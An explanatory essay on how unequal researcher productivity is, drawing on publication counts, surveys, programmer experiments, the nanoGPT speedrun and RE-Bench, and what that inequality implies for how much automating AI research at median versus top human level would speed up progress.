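# Unequal Researcher Productivity and When Automating AI Research Starts to Matter

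## The question and its terms

Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI now use their own AI systems to help build the next ones. A new model improves on the last partly because the company trains it with more computing power, and partly because of software progress, meaning better algorithms, data and training methods that produce a better model from the same computing power. Researchers and engineers make this progress, and AI does a growing share of the work. How much this will speed up software progress is an open question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international panel of experts, describes a pilot study in which forecasters gave an 18% chance that six years of advances would happen in two, even if AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

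Part of the disagreement is about people. Some researchers contribute far more than others, and nobody knows quite how much more.

A hypothetical company ranks its 1,000 researchers by how much each adds to its progress. One day it obtains AI workers exactly as good as the researcher ranked 500th, cheaply and in any number it likes. This is median-level automation. Later it obtains AI workers as good as the researcher ranked first, which is top-level automation. At which of these two points does progress speed up sharply?

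If researchers' contributions simply add up, median-level automation is enough, because some number of median researchers equals one star and the company can have as many as it wants. Inequality among the staff, however extreme, would only change how many copies it has to run. The best researcher matters in a way that copies of the median cannot replace only if something limits what more copies can achieve. All the workers might have to share a scarce resource, or there might be ideas that a median researcher would not find in any amount of time.

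### The research loop

AI research proceeds in a loop. Suppose a team wants a model that is better at mathematics for the same training budget. It chooses a direction, such as changing the mix of training data rather than the network architecture. It designs an experiment by deciding which mixes to compare, how small a model to use, and how many times to repeat each run. Someone writes the code, and once chips are available, the experiment runs for hours or weeks. The team then decides whether a small gain is real, whether it would hold in a much larger model, and what to try next.

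Writing the code and managing the run are engineering. The other steps require research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from their results. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, makes the same distinction, calling the two parts experiment implementation and experiment selection. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work and which parts of it might be automated.

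| Step | Kind of work | Interviewees' view in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a direction | Taste | Harder to automate; takes little time but is crucial to a project's productivity |
| Design the experiment | Mostly taste | Unclear; they disagreed on how formulaic it is |
| Code and debug it | Engineering | Easier to automate, and often time-consuming |
| Run it on scarce computing power | Engineering | Monitoring easier; organising training across many chips unclear |
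| Interpret the result | Taste | Harder to automate; needs deep reasoning in novel situations |

All eight expected automation over the following five years to centre on implementation rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. That forecast has held up poorly. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models a fixed research problem and had them design experiments and draw conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, did the implementation. The best model outperformed the recruited human experts. *TasteVal* did not test the choice of problem. *rTaste* (2026) studies that choice by having AI agents start from a published paper and decide for themselves what to investigate.

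Running the experiment takes less insight than the steps around it, yet it may limit the speed of the whole loop. Experiment compute, the computing power a company can spend on testing ideas, is limited, and once the chips are in constant use, adding a thousand coders does not add more chips. Better taste can still make each experiment more valuable. Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste by chip time, so someone who reaches an expert's score in half the expert's chip time has twice the expert's taste. On that definition, doubling taste helps as much as doubling the speed of the hardware.

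Engineering can also ease the bottleneck somewhat. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that cheap, fast coders could catch bugs before a run starts, stop failed runs early and find ways to do the same test at smaller scale. They guessed that if AI made coding about 100 times faster, research as a whole would speed up by a factor of five.

That factor is a progress multiplier, which measures how many times faster software progress runs with AI help than without it. Kokotajlo and Lifland define it by comparing two versions of the same company, neither of which may add much computing power. If one week of work with AI achieves what would take N weeks without it, the multiplier is N. The gap between 100 and five is a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit its overall speed. If coding takes half of every cycle and becomes instantaneous,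 the cycle runs only twice as fast.

A progress multiplier differs from a person's productivity, so the eightfold rise in code per engineer that Anthropic reports is not a multiplier of eight. The multiplier also differs from the speed of overall AI progress, because part of that progress comes from growth in training compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that part at about half, so a large multiplier on software would speed up overall progress by roughly half as much. In later work, the same group renamed the progress multiplier "AI R&D uplift".

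### Which skill, and at what level

Calling an AI "as good as a human researcher" doesn't specify which skill it has taken over, coding or taste, or what level it has reached in that skill, median or top. A system can be at very different levels in the two skills. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that the first AI to outclass a company's best coder would have taste at about the 25th percentile of the company's researchers. They estimated that it would still be at least as useful as a median researcher, because its coding would make up for its weaker taste. So "median" may describe a worker's overall value even when none of the worker's skills is near the median.

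AI Futures (2025), the forecasting group to which both men belong, treats the skills separately in its later model. An automated coder can replace a company's whole coding staff, though its taste may be poor. A superhuman AI researcher matches the best human AI researcher in every part of the job. The 2025 forecast also required it to be 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous than the human staff, but the later model drops this condition. The milestones therefore differ in both the skills required and the level of human performance to be matched. A forecaster who says that the step from automated coder to superhuman AI researcher is long could mean that taste is hard for machines or that the best human researchers are far better than typical ones, and those claims need different evidence.

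The distinction between coding and taste is open to question. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does not separate the two, so METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, treats it as a forecast of when automation arrives, not of how fast progress is afterwards. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) offers some experimental support for the distinction. A model trained to better judge which direction to take advised a separate model that carried out the tasks, and the success rate rose from 14.6% to 33.7%. At least in that setting, better judgment improved results without any change to the model carrying out the tasks.

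### Heavy tails and top shares

In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few very large values make up a large share of the total. Two kinds are common in studies of productivity. A lognormal distribution describes a quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve, and it arises when many factors multiply. If a researcher's output is the product of knowledge, judgment, persistence and skill with people, a researcher who is somewhat stronger in each produces much more. The upper tail of a power law falls as a fixed power of size, so extreme values are more common than under a lognormal.

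Researchers often cannot tell from data which of these they are looking at. *How much do people differ in productivity?*, a review of the academic evidence by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, recommends asking about the top share instead, which is the fraction of total output that comes from the top 10% or 1% of people.

Both distributions have a short formula for the share of total output that the top researchers produce. In a lognormal, the logarithm of output follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. The top 10% of people start 1.28 standard deviations above the middle of that curve. Weighting people by their output shifts the curve up by s standard deviations, so the top 10% produce a share Φ(s − 1.28) of the total, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the top 1%, the share is Φ(s − 2.33). In a pure power law with exponent a (greater than 1), the top fraction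 p of people produce a share p^(1 − 1/a) of the total.

| Distribution of output | Share of top 10% | Share of top 1% | 99.9th percentile as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equal | 10% | 1% | 1 |
| Lognormal, s = 0.42 | 19% | 3% | 3.7 |
| Lognormal, s = 1 | 39% | 9% | 22 |
| Power law, a = 3 | 22% | 5% | 8 |
| Power law, a = 2 | 32% | 10% | 22 |

For comparison, 80,000 Hours estimates that in many ordinary jobs the top 10% of workers produce about a quarter of the output, and the top 1% produce 3–4%. By contrast, about 1% of the founders in a sample from the start-up investor Y Combinator held 80% of the equity. Even if the best researcher in a thousand is nearly four times as productive as the median researcher, output can still be spread more evenly among researchers than among workers in ordinary jobs.

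These figures can be applied to the company of 1,000 by assuming that chips limit progress, that each researcher directs an equal share of them, and that total progress is the sum of what the shares yield. Median-level AI can then improve only on the choices of the 500 people below the median, which raises total progress by 12% if s is 0.42 and by 14% if s is 1. Top-level AI, directing every share, multiplies progress by 3.4 in the first case and by 13 in the second. This estimate is crude because real companies give their best people more than an equal share, and a thousand copies of one researcher would have the same blind spots. But if chips were not the limit and contributions added up, median-level AI would give as much progress as anyone would pay for, even with the same inequality among the staff, so a heavy tail does not settle the question by itself.

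A heavy tail in past output also does not show an equally heavy tail in ability. 80,000 Hours observes that a lottery has very unequal results even though every ticket has the same chance of winning. If luck explains part of the gap in output between the best researcher and the median, an AI that matched the best researcher's skill would outproduce the median researcher by less than the record suggests.

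### The median of which group

A leading AI company hires selectively, so "AI as good as the median researcher" is a more demanding standard inside the company than across the field. Suppose output in a field is lognormal with s = 1, and a company hires exactly the best 1% of the field. The company's median employee is then at the 99.5th percentile of the field and produces 13 times as much as the field's median member.

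If productivity is lognormal, selection also reduces inequality among the researchers a company hires. In the field as a whole, the researcher at the 99.9th percentile produces 22 times as much as the median. Within the company, the ratio is about five, and the top 10%'s share of output falls from 39% to 20%. Most staff are just above the hiring bar, and the weakest employee is only a fifth or so below the median. Kokotajlo and Lifland saw signs of this lopsided shape in salaries, where the median is much closer to the bottom than to the top. If the field instead followed a power law with a = 2, the ratio would stay at 22 wherever the company set its bar, because the upper part of a power law has the same shape as the whole. The choice between lognormal and power law therefore matters a good deal here, though it is hard to make from data. 80,000 Hours mentions in passing that distributions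 often become more heavy-tailed among higher performers, which is the opposite of what a lognormal would give.

Surveys, tests and forecasts use different reference groups, sometimes within one document. AI Futures measure a superhuman AI researcher against the staff of a single leading company. For superintelligence, they use a hypothetical "median professional", who would be the median if everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance test, had trained for the profession. The expert baseline in TasteVal is the best attempt on each task among two or more recruited specialists. The term "median-level automation" refers to the median at a leading AI company.

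### The main positions

Kokotajlo and Lifland hold that even within one company, researchers differ greatly in their taste in choosing experiments, and that without better taste, hardware and waiting time would soon limit progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) holds that most progress is incremental work that AI already does well, so the speed-up compounds even if AI never acquires good taste. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) likewise warns that substantial acceleration could come before full automation.

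Greenblatt and Lifland argue by symmetry in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* that if a company with a fiftieth of the working time, a fifth of the staff and nobody above the median would fall far behind, then one with 50 times the time, 50 times the staff and only world-class people should pull far ahead. A commenter on the LessWrong copy argues that the number of experiments near the frontier is the bottleneck on progress. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) argue in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* that weaker agents use up the improvements within their reach and then stall, so that "two agents are not as good as two humans". Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* questions how much can be inferred about skill from the enormous pay of a few people, since they also know trade secrets and manage teams, and there is no good way to quantify a researcher's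 quality.

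## Records of who contributed what

The oldest evidence that researchers contribute unequally comes from counts of published papers. In 1926 Alfred Lotka, a statistician at an American insurance company, used an index of chemistry papers and a chronicle of discoveries in physics to count how many people had made one contribution, how many had made two, and so on. In both fields, the number of people with n contributions was close to 1/n² of the number with one. For every 100 chemists with a single paper, there were about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. Roughly 60% of authors appeared only once.

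Under Lotka's inverse-square law, the number of people with exactly n papers falls as 1/n². The number with at least n papers falls more slowly, as 1/n, which is a power law with exponent a = 1. A distribution with a tail that heavy has no finite average, so the top share depends on the largest number of papers anyone can write. If nobody writes more than 100 papers, the top 10% of authors write about 55% of all papers and the top 1% write about 19%. If the limit is 1,000, the shares rise to 68% and 38%.

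Much of this inequality comes from who is counted. Lotka's data include chemists who published once and then left research, but an AI company employs few such people. William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, studied a group more like an AI company's staff. In a 1957 paper, he counted the publications and patents of staff at several research laboratories, including Los Alamos and Brookhaven, and found that individual output was roughly lognormal.

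Shockley explained this by listing what it takes to publish a paper. A researcher has to think of a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop, write well, learn from criticism, submit the paper and persist through the revisions. If output is proportional to the product of these eight skills, someone who is 50% better than a colleague at each produces about 26 times as much (1.5⁸).

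The spread also depends on whether people who are good at one skill tend to be good at the others. Suppose each skill has a standard deviation of 0.25 on the log scale, so that a researcher one standard deviation above the median is 28% better at it. If the eight skills vary independently, output has s = 0.71 and the best researcher in a thousand produces nine times as much as the median. If the skills correlate at 0.5, s is 1.5 and the ratio exceeds 100.

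On Shockley's account, an AI that matched the 26-fold star in seven skills and an ordinary colleague in the eighth would still produce two thirds as much as the star, while an AI with almost none of one skill would produce almost nothing. But a lognormal curve does not prove his explanation, because the same curve can arise among people who started out equally able. If every success makes the next one a few per cent easier, through grants, students and reputation, these small gains also multiply and produce a lognormal distribution.

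### Productivity apart from output

The number of papers a researcher publishes depends on their funding and available time as well as their skill. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, tried to separate skill from these resources by asking professors at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties.

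In the simplest version of their method, a researcher turns each unit of input into α units of output, and every researcher values a unit of output at p. One more unit of input is then worth pα, so dividing the amount a researcher would pay for it by p gives α, the researcher's productivity. This avoids having to count papers or judge their quality. The full model has two inputs, money and time, and lets researchers differ in how much they depend on each. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for a dollar of research funding, and $68 to avoid an hour of administration.

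Within a broad field, the researcher at the 90th percentile is estimated to be about 52 times as productive as the one at the 10th. The ratio falls to about 29 when comparing people in narrower fields and with similar characteristics. Among both the top 20% and the top 1%, productivity follows a power law with an exponent of about 2 to 3, a much lighter tail than Lotka's. Differences in productivity account for 46% of the variance in log output.

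Bertolotti and colleagues regard this spread as an upper bound. They inferred professors' beliefs about their own productivity from answers to hypothetical offers, and a confident professor may overvalue the next grant. They also could not separate fixed ability from advantages built up over a career. The field-adjusted ratio for citations in their sample is 56, so a method designed to measure the productivity behind the records gives about the same inequality as the records themselves. This agreement supports the method, but it could also arise because professors infer their own productivity from their citation counts.

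Part of the study is relevant to how an AI company allocates chips. In the model, redistributing the same research money and administrative duties to maximise output raises total output by roughly 140–160%, partly because the most productive people then spend more hours on research. If the real gain is even half that large, it matters a good deal who directs a scarce resource.

### A lognormal or a power law

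A much larger sample points to a different distribution. In *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration*, Frota, Sampaio Filho and colleagues (2026) examined the careers of 26,876 Brazilian researchers who had held a prestigious national fellowship and written 2.4 million articles between them. A lognormal with s = 0.75 and a median of 68 articles fitted the number of articles per researcher far better than a power law did. To check the fit, Frota and colleagues drew 10,000 artificial samples from a lognormal, and nearly half fitted the curve less well than the real data did.

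The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Frota and colleagues counted articles without adjusting for funding or quality, and their sample includes only people with at least ten articles and a career of ten years or more, which excludes the one-paper authors who dominated Lotka's lists. Bertolotti and colleagues estimated a power law only in the upper tail of their distribution, where it is very hard to distinguish from a lognormal.

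On a graph with logarithmic axes, the number of people above each level of output falls along a straight line under a power law, and the slope of the line is the exponent. Under a lognormal, the line bends gradually. A lognormal whose 90th percentile is 29 times its 10th has s = 1.3. Its slope is 2.0 where the top 1% begins and 2.6 where the top 0.1% begins, both within the range that Bertolotti and colleagues found for their power law. Their sample has about 4,000 professors, so the top 1% is 40 people and the top 0.1% is four, which is too few to show such a gradual bend. 80,000 Hours found that many published papers compare the two distributions badly and that lognormals usually seem to fit somewhat better.

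The choice of curve makes a large difference for extrapolation. A power law with a = 2 and this lognormal have almost the same slope at the start of the top 1%, but the best person in 100,000 produces 32 times as much as someone at the 99th percentile under the power law and 13 times as much under the lognormal. A top share avoids this problem because anyone with the data can add up what the top tenth produced without choosing a curve. The shares below come from the fitted curves, since the underlying data are not all public, but they depend much less on the far tail than a claim about the best researcher does.

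| Evidence | Quantity | Share of top 10% | Share of top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotka, with a limit of 100 to 1,000 papers | Papers, everyone who published | 55–68% | 19–38% |
| Bertolotti and colleagues, as a lognormal with s = 1.3 | Believed productivity, US professors | 51% | 16% |
| Frota and colleagues | Articles, elite Brazilian researchers | 30% | 6% |

The top share is smaller in groups that are more selective and whose members are closer to being professional researchers with long careers, though the three rows also measure different things. The staff of a leading AI company are also a selected group, so the bottom row is probably a better guide to them than Lotka's law. Even so, counting every paper equally is a poor way to measure progress.

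### Few ideas or few people

In machine learning, researchers can measure progress itself, at least in part, by how much computing power a new method saves. But gains can be concentrated in a few ideas without being concentrated in a few people, and the reverse is also possible. One idea could account for most of a decade's progress even though twenty people shared the work and a rival team would have had the same idea a year later. Or progress could consist of a thousand small improvements, most of them made by the same five people.

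The best evidence on ideas comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They replaced components of modern language models, one at a time, with their older equivalents and measured how much more computing power the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. They also trained models of different sizes and found that, for nearly all the components, the savings did not grow with scale.

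Two innovations differed from the rest in that they save more computing power the more of it a developer has. One was the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The other was the "Chinchilla" rule for splitting a training budget between a larger model and more data, which DeepMind published in 2022 and which replaced a rule that OpenAI researchers published in 2020. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total saving of 3,360 times since the LSTM at the scale of 2023. The Transformer contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule 3.7 and everything else 2.6. Because these factors multiply, the natural way to divide the credit is by their logarithms, which gives 72% to the Transformer, 16% to Chinchilla and 12% to the rest.

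The estimate extrapolates a trend from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters to budgets many thousands of times larger. The two innovations still account for most of the gain if the assumed difference in trend changes by 25%. The experiments did not test improvements in training data, and the study ends in 2023, before most of the work on reasoning models. An earlier estimate put the total saving at about 22,000 times. If that figure is right and a long tail of small improvements explains the whole difference between the two estimates, the two large innovations still account for 72% of the progress.

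So a few ideas probably produced most of the gains, but it is much less clear that only a few people were responsible. The Transformer paper has eight authors and notes that all contributed equally, and the Chinchilla paper has 22. The Chinchilla gain came from correcting the 2020 rule, whose ten authors, several of them among the best-known researchers in the field, had relied on models that were too small and had left some parameters out of the count. The size of the Transformer's contribution also depended heavily on people who had no part in inventing it. Gundlach and colleagues put the saving at 77 times for 2017 budgets, and it reached 352 times only because companies later bought far more chips.

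One researcher, Noam Shazeer, contributed to three of the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues analyze. He co-wrote the Transformer paper with seven others, was first author of the 2017 paper that brought mixture-of-experts layers to large language models, and was sole author of the 2020 paper that introduced SwiGLU, a component of most current models. Three successes with different collaborators are better evidence of unusual ability than one large success, though picking out a name after the fact makes a pattern look stronger than it is.

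Author lists add little more to the analysis because they do not separate the person who had the idea from the person who debugged the code. They have also grown too long to be useful, with more than a thousand names on Google's first Gemini report. Even a perfect record of who did what would not show how to divide the credit. In Gundlach and colleagues' small models, the savings from the individual components multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but the components together saved only a factor of 7.9. Crediting each inventor with the full effect of their invention would therefore assign more credit than the total progress.

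### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, comes close to providing a list of each gain and who made it. Anyone may try to train a small language model, with 124 million parameters, to a fixed level of accuracy on eight Nvidia H100 chips in less time than the current record. The training data stay the same, and each record builds on the code of the one before. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. Four of those records are credited jointly to a person and an AI system.

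METR (2026) used an AI coding tool to sort the records by the depth of the idea behind them. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as tuning settings or adopting a new software library, account for a factor of 21 out of the total 31-fold gain, or nearly 90% on a log scale. Only the third record counted as a breakthrough. It introduced Muon, an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training). Muon cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, about 7% of the total gain on a log scale. Four other steps were larger. One came mainly from switching to a newly released library for computing attention, and another mainly from tuning the learning rate and changing how the model encodes word positions.

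Muon then spread beyond the competition to large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, so the seconds it saved in the speedrun were a small part of its value. Most of the other records have had no comparable influence. Ideas that saved fairly similar amounts of time in the speedrun vary enormously in their wider usefulness. A company that judged its researchers by a local measure like training time would have rated Muon's inventors only slightly above the people who upgraded the software.

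The list of records in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024), the project's public code, can be used to count contributions by person. A version from October 2025 covers the first 41 records, which brought the time down to 2.345 minutes. The table divides the gain on a log scale, splits joint records equally among the people named, and excludes the 45-minute starting point. It lists 24 people.

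| Contributor | Records | Share of whole gain | Share in records 2–21 | Share in records 22–41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keller Jordan | 10 | 41% | 44% | 10% |
| KoszarskyB | 3 | 16% | 17% | 0% |
| Grad62304977 | 4 | 13% | 14% | 0% |
| YouJiacheng | 5 | 8% | 9% | 0% |
| classiclarryd | 9 | 5% | 0% | 54% |
| 19 others | – | 18% | 16% | 36% |

Four of the 24 people produced 78% of the gain, which is about as unequal as a lognormal with s = 1.7. Taken at face value, this is a heavier tail than Bertolotti and colleagues found among professors.

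The last two columns, however, suggest that the difference between Jordan's and classiclarryd's totals may have little to do with skill. Jordan founded the competition, and from June until October 2024 he was the only person to improve the record. He contributed to all of the first nine improvements, when large gains were easy to find because the starting code lacked many techniques that were already standard elsewhere. classiclarryd joined in July 2025 and set nearly as many records as Jordan, but received about a ninth of the credit because each record by then typically saved only a second or two. In this later period, classiclarryd was as dominant as Jordan had been earlier.

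The result also depends heavily on how one divides credit for joint work. Jordan's share is 22% if he gets credit only for records he set alone, and 60% if he gets full credit for every record with his name on it. Muon shows why no rule is obviously right. Jordan had developed several of its ingredients in an earlier competition on image recognition. A draft paper by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse prompted him to try the mathematical shortcut that made the method fast enough to use, and Bernstein and Newhouse were building on an older optimiser called Shampoo.

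The list also omits failed attempts. In May 2026 three students at Yale submitted a record as part of a course project. One of them, djdumpling (2026), reports in *modded nanoGPT WR* that most of the couple of dozen ideas they tried made training slower or less accurate. About a third of the ideas failed at the first trial run. The one that succeeded, an adjustment to the attention layers taken from a recent paper, changed about 15 lines of code and saved 0.6 seconds out of 81.8. The list therefore doesn't show whether someone who appears on it ten times made twelve attempts or five hundred.

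The records also don't show how many hours each contributor worked. From interviews with two prolific contributors, METR (2026) estimated in July that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, with a wide margin of error. Both the average gain per record and the effort behind it have stayed fairly steady since early 2025. If the 16-hour estimate held for everyone and for the whole period, Jordan's share of the gain would represent about 2,000 hours, or one year of full-time work, though the early gains almost certainly took less work than that. The records are consistent with a contributor reaching the top of this table by being much better than the others, by putting in much more time or by arriving first.

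We would expect steady returns to effort if progress depended mainly on the amount of competent labour. The speedrun may be unusually favourable to that view, because it rewards small, quickly testable improvements to a tiny model. In a follow-up to the origins study, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach found no record whose benefit clearly grows with scale as the Transformer's does. If the largest advances come from ideas whose benefit grows with scale, a competition at a fixed small size would miss those ideas and the people who are good at finding them.

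### From a record to an ability

Luck widens the gaps between researchers' past records. 80,000 Hours concludes that future output in fields such as science is probably still heavy-tailed, though less so than past output.

*Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Roberta Sinatra, Dashun Wang and colleagues, 2016) is the most direct attempt to separate luck from ability. It followed 2,887 physicists through their careers and measured each paper by its citations after ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between, so physicists did not get better at producing hits as they gained experience. A simple model reproduces the data by multiplying two numbers to get a paper's impact. The first is luck, drawn afresh for every paper from a distribution that is the same for everyone, and the second is a number called Q, which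 is specific to each scientist and stays constant for life.

Both numbers are lognormal, and on the log scale luck has more than four times the variance of Q. The impact of single papers therefore has a heavy tail, and the best paper in a thousand receives about 27 times as many citations as the median paper. Q is much less unequal. Its s is about 0.46, so the best physicist in a thousand has roughly four times the median Q, and the top 10% have 21% of the total. That is close to the most equal lognormal considered earlier, in which the top 10% of researchers produce 19% of the output.

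Even Q may overstate differences in skill, because it includes every lasting advantage a scientist has, such as a good laboratory or a famous name. Two studies suggest that such advantages are real but modest. *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2014) examined papers that American biomedical researchers had published before they received a prestigious appointment. The appointment could not have made these papers any better, so any increase in their citations, compared with similar papers by other scientists, would be due to status alone. Citations rose slightly, and only for a short time.

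If advantage accumulates, researchers who finished their doctorates at the same time should become more unequal as they age. The Brazilian study, by Frota and colleagues, found this pattern using the Gini index, which runs from zero for perfect equality to one when a single person has everything. The index for publications was about 0.4 and rose by 0.019 with each decade of career age, so thirty years would add about 0.06. Most of the inequality was already there among the younger researchers. However, the study compared different people at different ages rather than following one group over time, and the increase would not include advantages from before or during the doctorate.

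Since Q is constant, strong researchers can be identified in advance, given enough evidence. One paper is weak evidence, because Q explains less than a fifth of the variation in impact between single papers by different physicists. In an average over 20 papers, luck largely cancels out, and Q explains about four fifths of the variation. 80,000 Hours cites evidence that scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, predict how much the contestants later publish. Small differences in reliability can also produce large and predictable differences in output. If a project has 20 steps and fails when any one goes wrong, a researcher who gets each step right 95% of the time completes 36% of projects, and one who gets each step right 90% of the time completes 12%.

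AI has too few landmark ideas for this kind of averaging. Most of the people behind the Transformer or the Chinchilla rule have made only one advance of that size, and one success is weak evidence about whether they will have another. Researchers with a long series of successes provide better evidence of how much top-level ability adds, but there are few of them.

If the physicists' numbers carried over to AI research, about one paper in fourteen by a median researcher would have more impact than a typical paper by the best researcher in a thousand. Enough copies of a median researcher would then produce a steady supply of excellent work, along with a much larger amount of ordinary work. A company could use the excellent work only if it had enough chips to test all the ideas, or could recognise the good ones before running the experiments.

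## Tests on set tasks

Career records mix skill with luck, seniority and hours worked. A test can remove much of the influence of those other factors by giving everyone the same task and starting point, and an AI can take it too. The drawback is that someone else has already chosen the problem. Programmers have the longest history of such tests, and the most quoted figure for how much programmers differ comes from one of the earliest.

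### The tenfold programmer

In the mid-1960s, most programmers handed in their programs and waited hours for the results. The System Development Corporation in California tested whether they would work faster with direct access to the computer. *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1968) describes the experiment. Twelve programmers, with an average of seven years' experience, each wrote and debugged two programs, one to evaluate algebraic equations and one to find the way through a maze. Each programmer debugged one program with direct access and the other with a two-hour wait for every run.

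Direct access helped, but the differences between people were far larger. The slowest programmer took 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest took six, a ratio of 28 to 1. For the maze program, the ratio was 26 to 1. Times for writing the code differed by a factor of 16 for the algebra program and 25 for the maze program.

The 28:1 ratio compares programmers who worked under different conditions. As Dickey pointed out in *Programmer Variability* (1981), the programmer who took 170 hours was working in machine code and had to wait for each run, and the recorded hours included the waiting. The one who took six hours had direct access and used a high-level language, which needs far fewer instructions. Dickey concluded that only about 5:1 was due to the programmers themselves. Using the same data, Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, got 14:1 by separating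 the two working conditions, and 9.5:1 by also leaving out the three people who used machine code. *Origins of 10X*, a defence of the tenfold figure by the software consultancy Construx, maintains that the gap is still more than tenfold after corrections. The groups were so small that the ratio depends heavily on who is left out.

The ratio of the best person to the worst would be a poor measure of inequality even in a perfect experiment, because it grows with the number of people tested. If speed is lognormal with s = 0.59, the spread in a later sample of 494 developers, the fastest person in a group of 12 would typically be about 7 times as fast as the slowest. In a group of 500, the ratio would be about 36, even though the underlying spread is the same.

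The ratio also depends on the slowest person, so it is a poor measure of how far the best are above the median, which is what matters for automation. Sackman and colleagues noted that the long tail in their data consisted of slow programmers, and they recommended tests to screen them out. Prechelt likewise found that the highest ratios usually came from one very slow person. Bertolotti and colleagues cite the 1968 experiment as a precedent for the large differences they estimate among professors, but the precedent is weak because their figure compares the 90th percentile with the 10th.

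### The same people on several tasks

Prechelt collected working times from 61 software-engineering experiments with 614 participants. To avoid relying on extremes, he compared the typical member of the slower half with the typical member of the faster half, and found that the slower one usually took about twice as long. Between the slowest and fastest quarters, the usual ratio was only two or three. Many participants were students, whose training was probably more uniform than that of working programmers, and some saved time by handing in worse work. But a 1984 study of 166 professionals from 35 organisations, which Prechelt cites, found nearly the same ratio between the halves, 1.9.

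Jørgensen's *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions* examсines four groups of developers, most of them professionals, who worked on 21 set tasks. The analysis counts only work of acceptable quality. On average, a developer at the 90th percentile was about four times as productive as one at the 10th, and the top fifth would produce around 40% of the output if everyone worked the same hours.

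In two of the groups, everyone did the same series of tasks, so Jørgensen could check whether the same people were fast each time. About 63% of the variance in log productivity came from lasting differences between developers, and the other 37% came from people doing unusually well or badly on a particular task. Bill Nichols of the Software Engineering Institute, who had earlier analysed the larger of these groups, put the task-to-task share at about half. In *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020), he reports that the same people were seldom the best or the worst from one task to the next.

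Jørgensen treats this second part as random, but some of it could be real skill at certain kinds of task. Each developer did each task only once, so skill cannot be distinguished from chance in the data. Jørgensen also overcorrects for this part by reducing the measured spread by 36%. That percentage applies to the variance, the square of the spread, so the spread itself should shrink by only about a fifth.

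With that correction, lasting differences have an s of about 0.36 among 20 experienced Norwegian professionals and 0.47 among the 494 developers in the larger group. If those differences are lognormal, the best developer in a thousand is three to four times as productive as the median. The larger group's figure is very close to the s of 0.46 for physicists' lasting differences in impact per paper. The match may be partly a coincidence, since one measure is speed on a small program and the other is citations after ten years. Jørgensen also found no sign that advantages accumulate, since the gaps did not widen with experience.

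### Research engineering against the clock

Writing a small program to a specification is very different from AI research. METR's RE-Bench (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) was designed to be closer. It has seven research-engineering tasks, such as speeding up a routine that runs on a graphics chip or using small experiments to predict the best settings for a larger training run. A score of zero means no improvement on the starting code, and a score of one means matching a strong solution prepared in advance. Sixty-one human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. They made no progress in 18% of the attempts and matched or beat the prepared solution in 24%.

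The AI agents of late 2024 did better than these experts when time was short, but worse when it was long. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the humans. With eight hours, the humans were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The 32 hours were a total over separate attempts by several people, and the best attempt counted, so differences between experts raised the human score. An AI could therefore be near the top of the human range in a short test and well below the middle in a long one.

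RE-Bench is one of the few tests with enough human attempts to give even a rough percentile. But it has only about ten attempts per task (71 over seven tasks), so the best human result on a task represents roughly the top tenth of the people METR recruited. An AI that beat that result might be as good as the best researcher in a thousand or only the best in fifteen.

Agents have improved a lot since then. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was and does not carry over to real training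 runs. The model clearly beat the human standard by a wide margin, but Anthropic gives only one figure for a skilled human, not a range, so we can't tell whether the best human engineer would reach 6 times or 60.

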